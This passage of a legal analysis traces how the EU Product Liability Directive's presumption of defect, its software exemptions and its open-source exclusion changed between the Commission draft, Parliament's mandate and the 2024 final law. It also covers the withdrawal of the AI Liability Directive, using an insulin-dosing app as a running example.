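| Council's position, June 2023 | Likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament's mandate, October 2023 | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final law, 2024 | Likely | No | Yes | Yes |

The co-rapporteurs' test would have helped claimants very little. Where courts already require a high degree of probability, a patient whose claim was 90% likely to be true might win without any presumption. In Ireland, the test would have been harder to meet than the ordinary standard of proof, so claimants would have had no reason to rely on it.

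The report contains both "highly likely" and "possible", probably because the co-rapporteurs wrote their statement for the draft report of April 2023 and did not update it. The committees discussed a draft numbered PE745.537v01 on 26 April, according to the Greek minutes of the meeting, the European Parliament's *Πρακτικά* (2023). The Greek edition of the October report, the European Parliament's *Έκθεση σχετικά με την πρόταση οδηγίας για την ευθύνη λόγω ελαττωματικών προϊόντων* (2023), is numbered PE745.537v02, so it is a later version of the same document. The statement and the amendments also conflict on lost data: the co-rapporteurs saw no need to cover it, while the committees covered losses above €1,000. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, "highly likely" was the co-rapporteurs' opening position and "possible" came out of bargaining with other groups.

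The Commission would also have required the claimant to prove that the product contributed to the damage. That would have been a serious obstacle for the insulin patient in the original dispute, whose collapse might have come from her afternoon run. She would have had to prove much of what the presumption was meant to spare her from proving. Parliament wanted a possible contribution to be enough. The Council removed the condition altogether, as the European Parliament's table of negotiating positions shows, and the final law did the same.

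The Council also added the words "in particular", which extend the rule beyond technical or scientific complexity. Claimants are therefore better off under the final law than under the Commission's draft, even though both texts use "likely". The two improvements came from the national governments.

Parliament's mandate would have limited the presumption of defectiveness for obvious malfunctions to normal use "as intended by the manufacturer", which was less generous to claimants than the final law's "reasonably foreseeable use". Parliament also wanted courts to presume the causal link between defect and injury if the product belonged to the same series as one already proven defective. This would have helped people injured by identical copies of an AI model, but the reasoning was weak because a shared defect does not show that the defect caused a particular injury. The final article does not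 include this presumption.

### The bargain behind "possible"

The Social Democrats (S&D) and the Greens had wanted to go further than "possible" and reverse the burden of proof. In March 2023, Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023) reported that both groups saw this as the only way for consumers to obtain justice over complex technical products. Commission officials had just explained to Parliament again why they had not proposed it.

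After the October vote, the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age* presented the word "possible" as the Social Democrats' achievement. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, who negotiated for the group in the Legal Affairs Committee, gave the example of software that malfunctions while helping a driver to park. The driver would have to prove only the possibility that the software was defective and caused the accident. She argued that proof would otherwise be impossible in practice, because nobody can expect an average consumer to know as much as an IT specialist.

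A driver's ignorance of software is a good reason to help consumers, but it supports disclosure and expert advice more than a low threshold, because an expert can make up for that ignorance. The threshold matters when the expert has read everything disclosed and still cannot tell whether the software was defective.

The committees adopted the mandate on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. Arimont's EPP and Botoş's Renew cast 17 of those 35 votes, one short of a majority, so the co-rapporteurs may have needed the Social Democrats, who cast eight. Botoş told Agence Europe that the negotiators had integrated "all the key elements" dear to the various groups. The concessions to industry probably included the €1,000 minimum for lost data and an exemption for small software makers, though the public documents do not show who traded what.

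The European Parliament's report lists 28 organisations that gave input on the draft. Twenty-two were companies or business associations, including Google, Meta, Amazon and several insurers' groups, and three were national governments. The other three were BEUC, which is the European federation of consumer organisations, a Romanian consumer protection authority, and a French association concerned with medicines. The list is voluntary and does not give any organisation's position, so it is evidence that businesses had access to the co-rapporteurs, not that they influenced them. The committees still adopted a threshold that business strongly opposed.

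### Whether "possible" amounted to a reversal

Two members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Eugen Jurzyca and Kosma Złotowski, attached a minority position to the October report. They objected to a "reversal of the burden of proof", which they thought could reduce legal certainty and raise costs for businesses and consumers. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU described Parliament's proposal in similar terms in its paper *Product Liability Directive* (2023), arguing that the "mere 'possibility'" of a defect would have forced a company to prove its innocence.

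Industry's objection was formally wrong. Parliament, the Commission and the Council all kept the general rule that the claimant must prove the defect and the causal link. The exception covered only complex cases, so it would not have helped the buyer of a broken chair. Even in complex cases, the claimant needed relevant evidence.

Some of Parliament's drafting gave opponents reason to worry. Parliament deleted the Commission's recital 35, which explained that the claimant must show a likely defect in order "to avoid a reversal of the burden of proof". The Council deleted the recital too, so the deletion alone proves little. But the Council moved the phrase about avoiding a reversal into recital 34, and the final law contains that reassurance. Parliament moved only the description of what the claimant must show, and changed "likely" to "possible".

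For AI products, the "possible" standard would have come close to reversing the burden of proof. A claimant who obtains disclosure has already presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and a plausible claim is almost by definition a possible one. The only other requirement would have been excessive difficulty in proving the claim, which someone suing over an AI system has to argue but not prove. Parliament suggested that the maker could contest this difficulty by demonstrating that the claimant had enough evidence to prove the defect, which few makers would want to argue in court.

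If nobody can explain why the insulin app recommended 12 units, the maker would usually have lost under a standard of "possible", just as it would under a reversal of the burden of proof. AmCham EU therefore had a good point about AI, but exaggerated when it described the proposal as an attempt to overturn product liability law as a whole.

### What an easier test might have cost

Industry mainly predicted more lawsuits and less innovation. AmCham EU warned of abusive litigation driven by lawyers and by investors who fund claims for profit. The technology industry made its case in Project DISCO's *Product Liability Directive*, published during the final talks. The industry argued that claimants should have to demonstrate a "significant probability" of a defect, and warned that a rule based on complexity alone would in effect shift the burden of proof to the makers of AI and other technological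 products.

Project DISCO also claimed that the new rules would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average. It gave no source for the figure, which concerned the whole law rather than the threshold. Jurzyca and Złotowski made the more careful criticism that the Commission's impact assessment neither clearly explained the scale of the problem nor analysed the law's overall net effect. That was a fair objection to a major reform, and the supporters of "possible" had no estimate of its effect either.

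The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose there are five claims about five different apps, each with a 20% chance of being defective, so that on average one is. If claimants only have to show that a defect is possible, and no maker can rebut the presumption, all five makers pay, four of them for safe products. If claimants must show that a defect is likely, no maker pays, and the person injured by the defective app gets nothing.

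The "likely" standard leads to fewer mistakes, but the Social Democrats could reply that a mistake usually hurts an injured person much more than an insured company. They could add that makers who expect to lose doubtful cases have a reason to test their products and keep good records. This reply is strong when the defendant is a large company but weak when it is a start-up that a single judgment could bankrupt.

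The "likely" threshold is a reasonable compromise for most products. It works less well for people with claims against AI products, because their evidence is often weak for reasons they cannot control. A lower threshold only for opaque products might have been fairer, provided the maker could rebut the presumption with good test results.

AmCham EU hoped that the word "may" in the Council's press release meant countries would have some discretion, but the final law uses "shall".

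### Small software makers and open-source developers

Parliament's mandate would also have exempted a software manufacturer from liability if it was a micro or small enterprise (broadly, one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets) when it put the software on the market. The exemption would have applied only if another business was liable for the same damage, so in principle the injured person would still have had someone to sue.

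Suppose a twelve-person start-up trains the dosing model and a large medical company builds it into the insulin app. Under Parliament's plan, the patient could have recovered compensation only from the medical company. If the start-up had sold the app itself and nobody else had been liable, it would not have been exempt.

This would have made proof harder. The start-up has the training data and the early test results, but the patient would have had little reason to sue a firm that could escape liability, so she could not have relied on the PLD to get that evidence. She would also have received no compensation if the medical company was liable but insolvent.

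The final law replaced the exemption with a much narrower protection in Article 12. A company that has compensated someone for damage caused by a defective component can often recover money from the component's maker. If the component is software from a micro or small enterprise, the two companies can agree in advance that the buyer will waive this right. Even with such an agreement, the patient can still sue the start-up and demand its evidence. The solution is sensible, but a start-up with little bargaining power may not get the agreement.

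Members disagreed about how much software the law should cover. Jurzyca proposed excluding open-source software, standalone software and "new innovative software", as Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* shows. That would have excluded the insulin app from the law. The Social Democrat René Repasi proposed covering "any kind of software" in an amendment recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Repasi largely won, because the PLD covers software whether or not it is part of a physical product.

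The Commission wanted to exclude open-source software, which anyone can use, modify and share, if its developers worked outside a commercial activity, but it mentioned this only in a recital. Parliament put the exclusion in an article and widened it to cover free and open-source software unless the supplier charged for it or used personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gave away an open-source AI model to attract customers to its other services might have escaped liability under that wording.

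The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), keeps the exclusion in an article but again limits it to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing software in an open repository does not by itself make the developer liable. Under recital 15, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the original developer is not.

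If the insulin patient's app were built on an open-source model, she could not sue the model's volunteer developers for their records, but her expert could download the same version and test it without a court order.

### The final votes

Parliament approved the final law on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. According to Parltrack, ECR members from at least eight countries abstained, and one from Slovakia, presumably Jurzyca, voted against. Jurzyca and Miroslav Radačovský, who belonged to no political group, had been the only two opponents in committee.

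These large majorities show little about members' views on the threshold, because members were voting on the whole law. But most Social Democrats must have supported the final text, since so few members opposed it or abstained. They evidently thought the law was worth having without the rule they had called a major win.

### The loss of the AI Liability Directive

In its 2022 proposal for the PLD, the Commission referred to the AI Liability Directive as a companion law on evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Parliament deleted that reference in its October 2023 mandate, and the final PLD does not contain it. Parliament was probably being cautious about citing a law that might never pass, since it still described the planned directive as a protection for consumers that December. The Commission announced the AI Liability Directive's withdrawal in February 2025 because it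 foresaw no agreement. Arimont does not appear to have taken a public position on the withdrawal.

The insulin patient loses fairly little from the directive's abandonment if she sues the app's maker, because the PLD does not require her to prove fault. But the directive would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system before suing, if the company had refused to provide it. Under the PLD, they can do this only where national law already allows it.

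The loss is greater for people whose claim is not against a producer. If a hospital had set up the app carelessly, the patient would have to sue it under national fault rules. The withdrawn directive would have let a court presume, under certain conditions, that the hospital's fault had led to the harmful output. National fault rules also govern many claims for harm that the PLD does not cover. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the PLD. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system therefore cannot use the PLD's presumptions, however opaque the system is.
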